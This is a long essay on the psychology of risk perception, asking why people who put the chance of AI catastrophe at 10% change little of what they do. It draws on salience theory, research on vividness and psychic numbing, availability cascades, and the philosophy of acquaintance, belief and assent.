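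The theory explains a puzzle posed by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If an experimenter replaces a 66% chance of $2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, most people switch to the riskier one. Next to a sure $2,400, the 1% chance of nothing stands out. When both options will probably pay nothing, the contrast between $2,500 and nothing attracts more attention. A small probability can therefore sway people in one setting and hardly matter in another, which a fixed weighting of probabilities does not allow. Bordalo and colleagues report strong support for the theory in their own experiments.

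Now take a gamble that resembles a risky technology, with a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 90% chance of gaining 1. The alternative is to get 0 for certain. Let t be 0.1 and d be 0.7.

| State | Probability | Gamble | Safe option | Salience | Rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 10% | −100 | 0 | 100 / 100.1 = 0.999 | 1 | 13.7% |
| Gain | 90% | +1 | 0 | 1 / 1.1 = 0.909 | 2 | 86.3% |

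The loss has a weight of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the other outcome has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7² = 0.441. Dividing 0.07 by their sum, 0.511, gives 13.7%, so the 10% chance of loss counts as about 14%, compared with about 17% under the prospect theory formula. The gamble is worth −9.1 on average with the true probabilities, but it seems to be worth −12.8 with these weights.

A sensible person refuses this gamble in either case, but the distortion matters when the possible gain is larger. By expected value, the gamble is worth taking once the gain exceeds 11.1. Someone who weights the loss at 14% requires a gain of 15.9, so she turns down gambles with gains between 11.1 and 15.9 that she ought to accept.

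If the loss never enters her mind, the gamble looks like a sure gain of 1, and she takes it. In this example, people would be too cautious when they think of the catastrophe and not cautious enough when they don't. When someone accepts a 10% estimate of catastrophe and carries on as before, that suggests she didn't think of catastrophe as a possible result of her decision. This interpretation goes beyond what Bordalo and colleagues claim, because they take the list of possible states as given and leave out choices where the probabilities are uncertain.

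The theory can also predict inaction when decision-makers do consider the catastrophe. Suppose a company believes that if it doesn't build a system, a competitor will. Building brings a gain of 1 if all goes well and a loss of 100 in a catastrophe. Holding back brings 0 if all goes well, but the catastrophe still has a 10% probability, and the loss is only slightly smaller, at 90. The two payoffs in the catastrophe are now so similar that its salience falls to 10 / 190.1, or 0.05, and the gain ranks first in salience. The company then treats the 10% chance of catastrophe as if it were only 7%.

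This distortion can change the decision. Under the true probabilities, building has an expected gain of 0.9 and an expected loss of 1.0, so the company should not build. Under the distorted weights, the gain is about 0.93 and the loss 0.72, so the company builds. Bordalo and colleagues allow for losses to hurt more than equal gains please when a gamble involves both. If that effect were strong enough, the company would not build, but the probability of catastrophe would still be weighted at less than 10%.

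To find out which explanation applies, one could ask people, just before they decide, to write down what might happen under each option. People who leave out catastrophe need a reminder, but those who list it under both options have already thought of it and are more likely to respond to evidence that their choice makes a difference.

### Does vivid information persuade?

If people overlook a catastrophe because they do not picture it, describing it vividly may still have little effect. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, likewise observed that vivid information often has no effect on attitudes, and sometimes makes them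 less favourable. They proposed that the effect depends on whether the thoughts that vivid information brings to mind support the message.

A vivid message may also seem more persuasive than it is. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than less vivid ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. Someone whose readers praise a gripping account of an AI disaster could easily overestimate how much it changed their minds.

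Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants in total, that compared vivid messages with plainer ones, such as photographs with diagrams or concrete words with abstract ones. On average, vividness shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. If attitudes follow a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the vivid message would agree with it more than one who saw the plain message, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. Without outliers, the shift in attitudes fell to 0.17 standard deviations, which lowers that chance to about 55%.

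Even the smaller figure may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out experiments that reported a nonsignificant result without enough detail to calculate the effect size, which probably removed some of the weakest effects. The results were also lopsided, as one would expect if journals rejected small studies that found no effect. A formal test for this lopsidedness fell just short of significance, and Blondé and Girandola concluded that publication bias was unlikely, which seems too confident.

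The most discouraging finding for AI risk is that vividness changed attitudes much less for negative topics, such as disease, than for positive ones, such as products on sale. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect. For intentions, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Vividness also had larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message, although only eight experiments on attitudes had measured this.

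So Taylor and Thompson were probably too pessimistic about vividness in general, but they may have been nearly right about vivid warnings. The experiments mostly tested students, and none of the pooled results measured what people did afterward. A vivid account of an AI catastrophe may still help someone who has never pictured one, if they remember it when they have to decide. Whether people remember stories better than statistics is a separate question.

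### When repetition takes the place of evidence

People also recall a danger more easily when they keep hearing about it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), described how this can lead to what they called an availability cascade. Someone voices a fear and others repeat it, which makes the danger easier to recall and so more plausible, and still more people then repeat it.

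Kuran and Sunstein identified two forces that can spread alarm about a danger. Some people know little about the danger and take other people's concern as evidence. Others have doubts but keep them quiet because they don't want to look callous or ignorant. Activists can exploit both forces by choosing which incidents to publicise. One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls next to buried chemical waste. They argue that alarm there in the late 1970s went well beyond what the evidence supported.

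Repetition is a poor guide to how likely a danger is. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% probability that a danger is real, and that an expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real than if it isn't. One warning should raise her probability to about 2%. Warnings from ten experts who reached their views independently should raise it to about 91%. Ten articles about the same expert's warning should leave it at about 2%, but they may make the danger as easy to recall as ten separate warnings would.

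Many news outlets reported Hubinger's estimate in September 2026, but they were all repeating one person's judgment. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence because many researchers answered it, well before that publicity began, though earlier publicity may have influenced them. In the Delphi study, anonymity removed most of the pressure to give respectable answers, but later ratings could still have shifted towards earlier ones.

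One way to tell a justified alarm from a cascade is to trace the claims back and count how many people reached them independently, and from what evidence. Another is to ask what would make those people less worried. An expert who names a test result that would lower her estimate, and lowers it when that result arrives, is not just reacting to other people's alarm. If worry rises and falls with the number of headlines, whatever the findings are, a cascade is the better explanation.

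Evidence that a fear spread by repetition does not show that the fear is false. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns that spread fear this way sometimes do good, and a true warning may need a cascade of repetition to reach most people.

Silence can spread in a similar way. If nobody at a meeting mentions the chance of catastrophe, each person may take the others' silence as a sign that there is nothing to discuss, even if several of them privately put the chance above 10%.

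## Why larger numbers of deaths do not produce larger feelings

An official may keep the chance of catastrophe in mind while making a decision and still feel very little about it. That could matter, because people judge dangers partly by their feelings. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) distinguishes "risk as feelings", an instinctive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and evidence. The two kinds of judgment would agree if feelings grew in proportion to the number of deaths and their probability. Psychologists have reported many experiments in which feelings do not grow this way, but several of the best-known results have failed to replicate.

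### Feeling as evidence and feeling as a force

Slovic and his colleagues (2002) described a mental shortcut they call the affect heuristic, in which people judge how risky a technology is by how they feel about it. If people learn that a technology is more useful than they thought, they like it more and tend to judge it less risky. Learning that it is riskier also tends to make them judge it less useful.

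Neither inference is sound, since a technology can be both useful and dangerous. If people judge AI the same way, a man who enjoys using a chatbot to write his letters may think extinction less likely for that reason, although his enjoyment is not evidence about the risk.

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued that people's feelings at the moment of decision often differ from their own assessment of the risk and can influence the decision directly. A nervous flyer may know that flying is safer than driving and still take the car. The opposite case is more relevant to AI, where a researcher may estimate the risk at 10% but feel calm. The affect heuristic implies that her calm should lead her to lower the estimate, whereas *Risk as Feelings* implies that she can keep it and carry on as before. The second account fits people who state high probabilities in public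 but don't change what they do, though they may have other reasons.

### Do frightened people hear the difference between 1% and 10%?

Strong feeling might make people act, but it might also make them less sensitive to the odds. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) compared emotional outcomes, such as a kiss from a film star, with sums of money. People preferred the money when either prize was certain, but the kiss when the chance of winning was small. They would pay only somewhat more to avoid a nearly certain electric shock than to avoid an unlikely one.

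Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that emotion exaggerates the distortion that prospect theory describes. People react strongly when a probability rises from zero to something small, then react little to further increases until it approaches certainty. A stronger distortion corresponds to a lower value of g in the formula for decision weights. If fear lowered g from 0.69 to 0.4 (a value chosen only for illustration), a 1% chance of loss would count as about 11% instead of 4%, and a 10% chance as about 19% instead of 17%. Cutting the estimate from 10% to 1% would then reduce its weight by only 40%.

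If this is right, a sceptic who persuades a frightened audience that the risk is 1% rather than 10% probably wouldn't calm them much. The difference would matter most to people who feel little about either number.

The evidence is too weak to rely on, though. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, found a very small difference in the opposite direction (0.08 standard deviations). FORRT's atlas of replications lists the attempt to replicate *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* as failed. That attempt tested attractive prizes, so it does not refute the result for electric shocks. Other researchers have also found that people choose differently between medical treatments than between sums of money. It remains plausible that dread dulls people's sensitivity to probability, but the evidence does not justify assuming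 that it makes 1% and 10% interchangeable.

### How much worse ten times as many deaths seems

Psychologists use the term "psychic numbing" for the way concern flattens as the number of deaths rises. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used it earlier for what happened to survivors of Hiroshima, who told him they very quickly "ceased to feel". The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man, but added, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." The philosopher Günther Anders made a related point about the limits of imagination.

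Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, compared this flattening with the way people perceive light. In some experiments, a lamp four times as intense as another looks only twice as bright. A formula describes the pattern:

perceived size = k × (actual size)^b

Here k is a constant that sets the scale, and b measures how quickly perceived size grows with actual size. If b is 1, doubling the actual size doubles the perceived size. For the lamp, b is 0.5. In an earlier experiment on how people perceive death tolls in wars, b was 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seems only about twice as large.

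Human extinction caused by AI would kill about 8 billion people, 8,000 times as many as a disaster that kills a million. Under the formula, with b at 0.32, it would seem only about 18 times as large. Suppose a minister has to choose between removing a 1% chance of extinction and removing a 50% chance of the smaller disaster. The first saves 80 million lives on average and the second saves half a million. But if the minister multiplies each probability by how large the disaster seems, the smaller disaster looks almost three times as urgent.

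This extrapolates the formula far beyond the wars in the experiment, and b also depends on how the casualties are presented. When the researchers expressed the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, b rose to 0.99 and the flattening almost disappeared.

### Saving the same number from a larger disaster

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested whether numbing also affects decisions about saving lives. They told 162 students about a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 refugees alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit of sending the plane at 6.46 on average for a camp of 11,000 people and 4.54 for a camp of 250,000. The students said they would send it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude students who thought the plane would save many more lives in a small camp.

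In another experiment, 165 students imagined running a charity and said how many lives a treatment must save each year to justify $10 million in funding. About 65% gave higher numbers for deadlier diseases. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that kills 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that kills 290,000. Another 28% required the same number for every disease, and their median was 100.

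When the same students then saw side by side how many lives each treatment would save, most ranked the treatments by that number. So people can compare lives saved when they see the figures together, and numbing depends heavily on how an experimenter asks the question.

The replications suggest that numbing depends on the question even more than Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues thought. In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with 4,799 people in five rounds of data collection. The water-plane result held up both times. In the other original experiment, students compared aid for a large or small refugee camp with programmes for roads or jobs. They were keener on aid when it would save 4,500 people from the small camp than when it would save the same number from the large one. In all three replications, people were keener on aid to the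 large camp.

The original researchers had expected more numbing in that experiment, because the students never compared the two camps directly. Ziano and colleagues consider several explanations for the reversal, including how people compare the options and how much they know. Whatever the cause, numbing does not always occur when people value lives.

The refugee studies measure how much people value saving a fixed number of lives as the number in danger grows, not how bad they think the whole disaster is. People who care about the proportion saved should care a great deal about preventing extinction, since that saves everyone. They may care much less about a safeguard that lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, because the 80 million lives it would save on average are only 1% of humanity.

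### One child or eight

If people respond weakly to large numbers, an obvious remedy is to show them one victim. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested this in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for completing an unrelated survey, then gave each a letter inviting a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave facts about hunger in Africa, and others showed a photograph of one girl with a short description. People who read the facts gave $1.17 on average, and those who saw the girl gave $2.83.

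Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Among them, the average gift was $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 in response to the facts. The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to the girl.

Small and colleagues attributed the difference to sympathy, but their evidence was indirect, because people who saw the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the facts. Feelings and donations were more closely related among those who saw the girl and had not read the lesson, but this is suggestive at best.

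The effect itself has not held up well. In 2024, Maier and colleagues published a preregistered replication, with methods and analysis fixed in advance. They found no effect, and their results rule out all but a tiny one. FORRT also lists this replication as failed. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed 41 earlier results, in which the average correlation between identifying a victim and giving had been a weak 0.05. After they corrected for publication bias, it was 0.002.

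Another replication tested whether one victim moves people more than a group. In it, 1,835 Americans imagined donating up to $5 to save either one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs. They offered about $3 on average in every case, and neither the number of children nor identifying them clearly changed the donations or the distress and sympathy people reported. Many offered the full $5, so the limit may have hidden some differences.

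In this experiment, eight dying children did not distress people more than one did, although they ought to have. This result undermines the advice to illustrate a danger with a single victim, but it supports the broader claim that larger numbers of deaths do not produce larger feelings.

Outside the laboratory, larger groups sometimes attract more help. *Compassion for all* found that crowdfunding projects raised more money when the group of victims seemed larger. This contradicts the claim that compassion falls as numbers rise, but not the weaker claim that it rises less than proportionally. Only the weaker part of the numbing account seems to hold, and even that depends on how people see the numbers.

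Researchers also disagree about the cause, according to *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019), although reports of people helping one sufferer more than a large group are common. One explanation is that people have a limited capacity for feeling, so additional victims add little. Another is that people expect a large tragedy to overwhelm them, so they suppress their feelings before that happens.

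If the problem is a limited capacity to feel, no description of AI killing 8 billion people will produce a feeling in proportion to the deaths. If people are holding back their feelings to protect themselves, they may allow themselves to feel more once they see something useful they can do, an idea also found in research on fear appeals. Slovic, writing about genocide, took the limits of feeling as a reason to rely on moral argument, law and institutions.

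### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

People might also underrate extinction because they consider only the deaths. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked members of the public in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst. The study then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

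Only a minority judged extinction "uniquely bad", by which the researchers meant choosing the second difference as the greater one. This does not show that people were numb to the numbers. The first difference is the death of 80% of the people now alive and the second is the death of the remaining 20%, so anyone who counts only those deaths should judge the first four times as large. To judge the second greater, people have to give weight to something else, such as the generations who would never be born.

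The experimenters tested this by changing the question. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species instead of humans, or about a catastrophe that sterilised people without killing them. More also did so when told to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe but not from extinction. Most people judged extinction uniquely bad when the experimenters described a very good future that it would prevent.

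It seems, then, that many people had not been thinking about the distant future until someone mentioned it. Alternatively, the added descriptions may have changed the choice itself by removing some of people's doubts that the survivors would recover or have lives worth living. In either case, people who heard only the word "extinction" did not assume the long future that philosophers usually have in mind.

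This may help explain why Hubinger's estimate could circulate both as a chance of "the end of civilization" and as a chance that everyone dies, with little objection. To a reader thinking about immediate deaths, the two seem similar. The distinction makes little difference to whether people want such a disaster prevented, because participants in these studies did think humanity should prevent extinction. It matters more when governments have to choose between guarding against a disaster humanity could survive and guarding against one it could not.

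### A danger that is no longer far off

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think more abstractly about distant things, meaning those that lie far in the future, happen far away, affect other people or may never happen. An AI catastrophe once seemed distant in most of these ways, which could explain why people felt little about it.

The theory has a mixed record. Describing the local or near-term effects of climate change to make it feel closer has not reliably increased people's concern or willingness to act. Maier and colleagues reanalysed experiments on the theory and concluded that publication bias had led psychologists to substantially overestimate its effects. In three experiments on charitable giving, distance reduced people's willingness to help only when they could not identify the victims.

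Recent AI estimates have removed much of the distance. Hubinger's covers the next ten years, and the victims would include the reader and everyone she knows. If remoteness had been the main obstacle, these forecasts should have produced a much stronger response than Sanger and Volz found in Washington, though this is a rough test because officials may not have believed the shorter forecasts. The remaining distance is mostly the chance that the catastrophe never happens. The probability already measures that chance, so the theory adds little.

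## Knowing a danger by acquaintance and by description

People may hear a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe and carry on as before because they know human extinction only by description, not by acquaintance. In the loose sense of these terms, they have heard about the danger but never experienced it. Bertrand Russell made the terms famous, but his definitions are much stricter and cannot explain why anyone ignores AI risk. The loose sense offers a better explanation, though competing explanations place the problem elsewhere and lead to different remedies.

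### What we can know directly

In *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* (1911), Russell wrote that he was acquainted with an object when he was directly aware of it. He reused much of the essay in chapter 5 of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912; Standard Ebooks edition), where he added that this awareness involves no inference and no knowledge of truths about the object.

A woman looking at a table is acquainted with the brown she sees and the hardness she feels, which Russell called sense-data. She knows the table itself only by description, as the physical object that causes those sense-data, and she could doubt without absurdity that it exists. Russell held that we are also acquainted with things we remember sensing, our own thoughts and feelings, general ideas such as whiteness, and probably the self, but not with physical objects or other people's minds. We can therefore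 think about a material thing or another person only indirectly, by description (University of Notre Dame handout, 2011).

A description here is a phrase such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire". We know a thing by description when we know that exactly one thing fits the phrase. Before an election, we know that the candidate with the most votes will win, even if we don't know who that is. Some descriptions take us further from acquaintance than others. Bismarck's friends had seen and heard him, while readers of history have only a mass of facts about him. We know some facts about the man in the iron mask, but not who he was. About "the longest-lived of men", we know only what follows from the phrase.

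Russell's main principle is that we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with everything that makes it up. He reasoned that we can hardly judge or suppose something without knowing what we are judging or supposing about. No one today is acquainted with Julius Caesar himself, so someone who thinks about him must use a description, perhaps just "the man whose name was Julius Caesar". She is acquainted with the sound of the name in that description.

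### "AI causes human extinction" on Russell's terms

By this principle, a person can understand the sentence "AI causes human extinction" as well as she understands one about Caesar, even though nobody has sensed or remembered human extinction and future events are not on Russell's list. The event itself does not have to be part of the thought, any more than Caesar does. She can put together "human extinction" from ideas she already has, such as being human, being alive, and one time coming after another. "AI" can mean "the kind of machine that produced these words", which starts from the words on the screen in front of her.

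We know that somebody will win the election, but nobody knows that AI will cause extinction, and if the probability is 10%, it probably won't. Strictly speaking, then, nobody knows AI-caused extinction even by description, and we can only suppose it. Russell allowed for this, because he thought we often understand a proposition without knowing enough to judge whether it is true.

In this strict sense, people are not acquainted with anything outside their own minds, so a lack of acquaintance can't explain why they ignore the danger. A mother is not acquainted with her child, nor a driver with the lorry coming towards him, yet both act quickly. An engineer who is alarmed about AI is no more acquainted with the models she trains than a colleague who is not alarmed.

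Philosophers also dispute the distinction itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, it is an open question whether there is any privileged kind of knowledge by acquaintance. Wahl, in *Knowledge by description*, finds it unclear whether Russell thought there really was knowledge by description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* says that knowledge by description, as Russell introduced it, often seems to be just inference. If so, saying that we know AI risk "by description" only means that we have inferred it, which was already agreed.

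### William James and the looser meaning

People who use the distinction in conversation are usually closer to the American psychologist William James. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James contrasted "knowledge of acquaintance" with "knowledge-about". He knew the colour blue when he saw it and the flavour of a pear when he tasted it, but he could not pass on that knowledge to someone who had never had the experience. He could only tell his friends where to go and how to act so that they would probably meet the thing themselves. Knowledge-about comes from thinking about a thing and noticing how it relates to others.

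James treated acquaintance and knowledge-about as relative terms, so the same thought can count as knowledge-about compared with a simpler one and as acquaintance compared with a more explicit one. He also wrote of being acquainted with people and things he knew very little about, which Russell's definition would rule out.

*Russellian Acquaintance Revisited* (Proops, 2014) traces Russell's contrast between acquaintance and knowledge of truths to James, who took it from Hermann von Helmholtz and John Grote. On Proops's reading, Russell used another contrast, between acquaintance and description, against James, who seemed to hold that we can think only about things we are, or could be, acquainted with. Russell agreed that thought depends on acquaintance but denied that we can think only about such things. On this reading, his view doesn't support the claim that we can't properly think about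 extinction because we have never experienced it.

In the looser sense, a person knows a danger by acquaintance to the extent that she has perceived or felt it, or something like it, and can recall the experience. She knows it by description to the extent that she has only statements about it that she has read, heard or worked out. Acquaintance comes in degrees and can be with a kind of event, so a firefighter is acquainted with house fires although she has not yet experienced the next one. Nobody is acquainted with extinction, but people who have lived through a famine or a war know part of what it might involve.

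Knowing a danger by acquaintance is different from learning its odds by experience. A homeowner who lives through one flood learns a lot about what floods are like but very little about how often they happen.

### Not knowing how bad it would be

If acquaintance in the looser sense is what matters, someone who says there is a 10% chance of AI catastrophe and carries on as before lacks some knowledge. She has the probability she needs to calculate the expected loss, but only a faint idea of how large the harm would be.

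In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul makes an argument of this kind, though not about disasters. Some experiences, she argues, teach us things we could not learn otherwise, and may also change what we care about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. A person cannot tell beforehand what such an experience would be worth to her, so she cannot weigh it against the alternatives in the usual way. Statistics about how other people found it don't solve the problem, because she still doesn't know what it would be like for her.

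A catastrophe with survivors would probably be an experience of this kind. Extinction fits less well, since nobody would be left to find out what life is like afterwards. Paul's argument also concerns choices that depend on what an outcome would be like for the person choosing. But an official can see that eight billion deaths would be terrible without knowing what it would be like to be among the dead, and parents vaccinate their children against diphtheria without ever having seen a case. Even where people do need to know what an outcome is like, those who don't could just as well fear it too much as too little.

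In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that people can now produce far more than they can imagine or feel. His main example was the atomic bomb. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people and know the figure, but they cannot picture that many deaths, let alone mourn them. Paul thinks only the experience itself can supply what is missing, whereas Anders thought people could deliberately stretch their imaginations and had a duty to try.

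Anders may have been too hopeful about this. In the replication where people considered saving one sick child or eight, they were not clearly more distressed about the eight. Eight children are easy to picture, so limited imagination can't be the whole problem.

On either account, the person's estimate is sincere. More evidence about the probability should change her behaviour little, but experiencing something like the danger should change it, even if her estimate stays at 10%. People who have lived through comparable disasters should also do more in response to the same estimate than people who have not. The remedy is to bring her as close to experiencing the danger as is safe, or to have her rely on people who have come closer.

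The jump in flood insurance after a flood gives this diagnosis some support. But the number of policies later fell back, and some of the people who dropped theirs presumably still knew what a flooded house is like. That knowledge therefore does not seem to be enough to keep people acting.

### Saying it and only half believing it

Alternatively, she may not fully believe what she says. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means being disposed to act, feel and reason in ways that fit it, and that sincerely saying it is only one of those dispositions. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he imagines a man named Ben who learns that a bridge on his route to work is closed, then sets off towards it the next day as usual. He also imagines Juliet, who sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised when a black student says something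 clever. Schwitzgebel thinks such people are somewhere between believing these things and not believing them.

Applying this to a probability takes some care, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks it probably won't happen, and she should go on doing most of what she did before. Suppose a bank promises to pay her £1,000 in ten years. A 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect it makes the promise worth a tenth less to her, which is about the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate. So the fact that she still pays into a pension is almost no evidence of whether she believes her estimate.

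Precautions that take little effort are a better test. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. If she thinks a measure would do that much and take only an afternoon, but she never gets round to it, her belief looks incomplete. Other signs are whether she brings up the danger unprompted when she makes plans, and whether she is astonished when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous.

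If Schwitzgebel's account fits her, she will seem to hold different beliefs in different settings. She might say 10% in an interview and then reason in a budget meeting as though the figure were zero. Another argument for the 10% would not help much, because she already accepts that figure. She would need to practice using it, for instance by writing it into her plans and making decisions that depend on it, until she takes it into account without effort.

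One objection is that "in between" names the pattern without explaining it. The account describes Ben and Juliet the same way, but his trouble seems to be habit and hers prejudice, so they would need quite different help.

### Believing it fully and not being moved

John Henry Newman, an English theologian and later a cardinal, thought that people could accept something without reservation and still do nothing about it. In *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870), the source of Newman Reader's *Notional and Real Assent*, he distinguished two ways of accepting a proposition. A person gives notional assent when she thinks of it in abstract terms, and real assent when she pictures actual things, drawing on experience or a vivid account. Newman thought she accepted it equally firmly either way, but that only the images had much influence on her.

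The philosopher H. H. Price gave an everyday example in his lecture *Newman's Distinction between Real and Notional Assent* (Gifford Archives). Every schoolchild agrees that the United States is a large country, but someone who spends three and a half days crossing it by train grasps that fact in a new way.

Newman's best-known example, in the section *Real Assents*, is a letter by the Duke of Wellington warning about the state of Britain's defences. Nobody disputed it, but for years nobody acted on it. Eleven years later, someone tried to kill Louis Napoleon, and French colonels turned their anger on Britain. The public could now picture the danger, and men began to join volunteer forces. But the colonels' anger was also new evidence that France might attack, so people may simply have raised their estimate of the risk.

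The slave trade is a better example of Newman's argument. Many people had already acknowledged that it was wrong, but they acted only after an organised campaign had produced a great many tracts and speeches, even though the wrong itself had changed little.

Newman used "opinion" to mean accepting that something is probable, and he argued that opinion is always notional because "probable" is an abstract word. If so, nobody can give real assent to a 10% chance, which is a problem for estimates like Hubinger's. People can give real assent only to a picture of something happening, and that picture doesn't include a probability. So whatever makes the danger real to people will tend to make them forget how probable it is. Newman similarly thought that we can accept a calculation that ends in billions without grasping what a billion is.

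Newman thought that hope, fear, affection and self-interest move people to act, and that an image only gives those motives an object. A poet may vividly imagine the rewards of military genius without wanting to command an army. Similarly, an engineer could picture an AI catastrophe clearly and still not act, if nothing she wants depends on her preventing it.

A vivid image is not evidence either. Newman warned that never having seen a thing happen any other way makes us believe more strongly but gives us no reason to. His warning might apply to someone who has used chatbots for years without harm. However, he was criticizing philosophers who would not listen to evidence for miracles. His warning is a reason to consider the evidence for an unheard-of event, but it doesn't help us judge whether that evidence is any good.

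Price thought that Newman had drawn the line too sharply, since we can't accept any proposition without using some abstract ideas. Newman had also assumed that other people's mental images were as rich as his own. When Francis Galton later asked people to picture their breakfast table and describe the image, some had no image at all. Abstractions can also preoccupy people without images, as when a mathematician loses sleep over whether one statement follows from another. A researcher who responds to abstractions this way might change careers over a 10% estimate without picturing anything.

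Tamar Szabó Gendler also separates what people believe from how they react. *Alief and Belief* (2008) describes the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors believe it will hold them, but some tremble when they step onto it. Gendler called the state behind the trembling an "alief", an automatic combination of an impression, a feeling and an urge to act, in this case something like "high up, frightening, get off". People form aliefs from what they see and what they are used to, even when they believe the opposite. In one experiment she discusses, people were reluctant to eat sugar from a bottle labelled as cyanide, although they themselves had chosen where to put the label.

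Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% and carries on as before is in the opposite position to the visitor on the walkway. She believes there is a danger, but a quiet office and a polite chatbot give her an alief of safety. If this account is right, she will follow her estimate when she plans slowly and on paper but forget it when she acts out of habit. The remedy is to change her habits or her surroundings, because argument affects only the belief.

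Aliefs may not be a separate kind of mental state. Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Against Alief* (2013) that an alief with enough content to explain what people do is hard to tell apart from a belief. If he is right, the woman in the office has two conflicting beliefs about the danger, which again means she is only half convinced of it.

### Telling the three apart

The accounts give three diagnoses of the person who states 10% and carries on. Each predicts that something different would change what she does.

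| Diagnosis | Accounts | What to expect of her | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does not know how bad the outcome would be | James's distinction, Paul, Anders | Reminders do little, but meeting something like the danger changes what she does | Contact with similar dangers, witnesses, deliberate use of the imagination |
| She only half believes the estimate | Schwitzgebel | She reasons from 10% in some settings and from almost zero in others | Practice in making decisions that depend on the number |
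| She believes it, but it is not on her mind or does not move her | Newman, Gendler | She acts when something reminds her or gives her a motive, then lapses | Images, reminders, changed habits and incentives |

None of them applies to someone who only appears to carry on as before. Hubinger still works at a company that builds the systems he fears, but his job is to make them safer, so he may be acting on his estimate as well as he knows how.

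Suppose an engineer who approves each new version of a model puts the chance of extinction over the next decade at 10%. To find out which diagnosis fits, her manager could start by printing that figure at the top of the approval form. If she begins to ask for more tests, she believed the estimate all along but hadn't been thinking about it. If she signs as before, the manager could ask her to write down how much this release adds to the 10% and the downsides of waiting a month. An engineer who only half believes the estimate may start to back away from it once a decision depends on it.

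She might also believe her estimate, agree that it justifies a month's delay, and sign anyway. Perhaps she doesn't really grasp how bad the outcome would be, and would hesitate if she had seen a smaller disaster firsthand. Or she may understand the danger and believe her estimate, but expect a competitor to release a similar model next week whatever she does.

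## Whether feeling should follow the number

An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and carries on as before may not need to feel or do more. Her calm could be a sign that the argument for danger is weak, or the estimate could be too unreliable to act on, whatever she feels about it. The explanations so far assume that, given what she believes, she ought to feel and do more.

### A convinced head and an unconvinced gut

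The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people should trust that calm less than they do. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls that when someone first mentioned the danger to him, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong enough to work on the subject for years, but the danger still didn't feel real to him. When he thought about nuclear war he saw charred cities, and for pandemics he saw body bags. For AI he had only "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. A colleague suggested "whirling knives" when Carlsmith asked him late one night how to picture AI killing everyone.

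Carlsmith described this as having a convinced head and an unconvinced gut. At first he took the mismatch as a reason to doubt the arguments. He changed his mind after repeatedly feeling surprised by things he had already predicted. In April 2023, for instance, researchers published an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He at once felt it was more likely that he was living in a simulation himself. But he had learned almost nothing new, because a friend had told him months earlier that such experiments were coming, and he had agreed.

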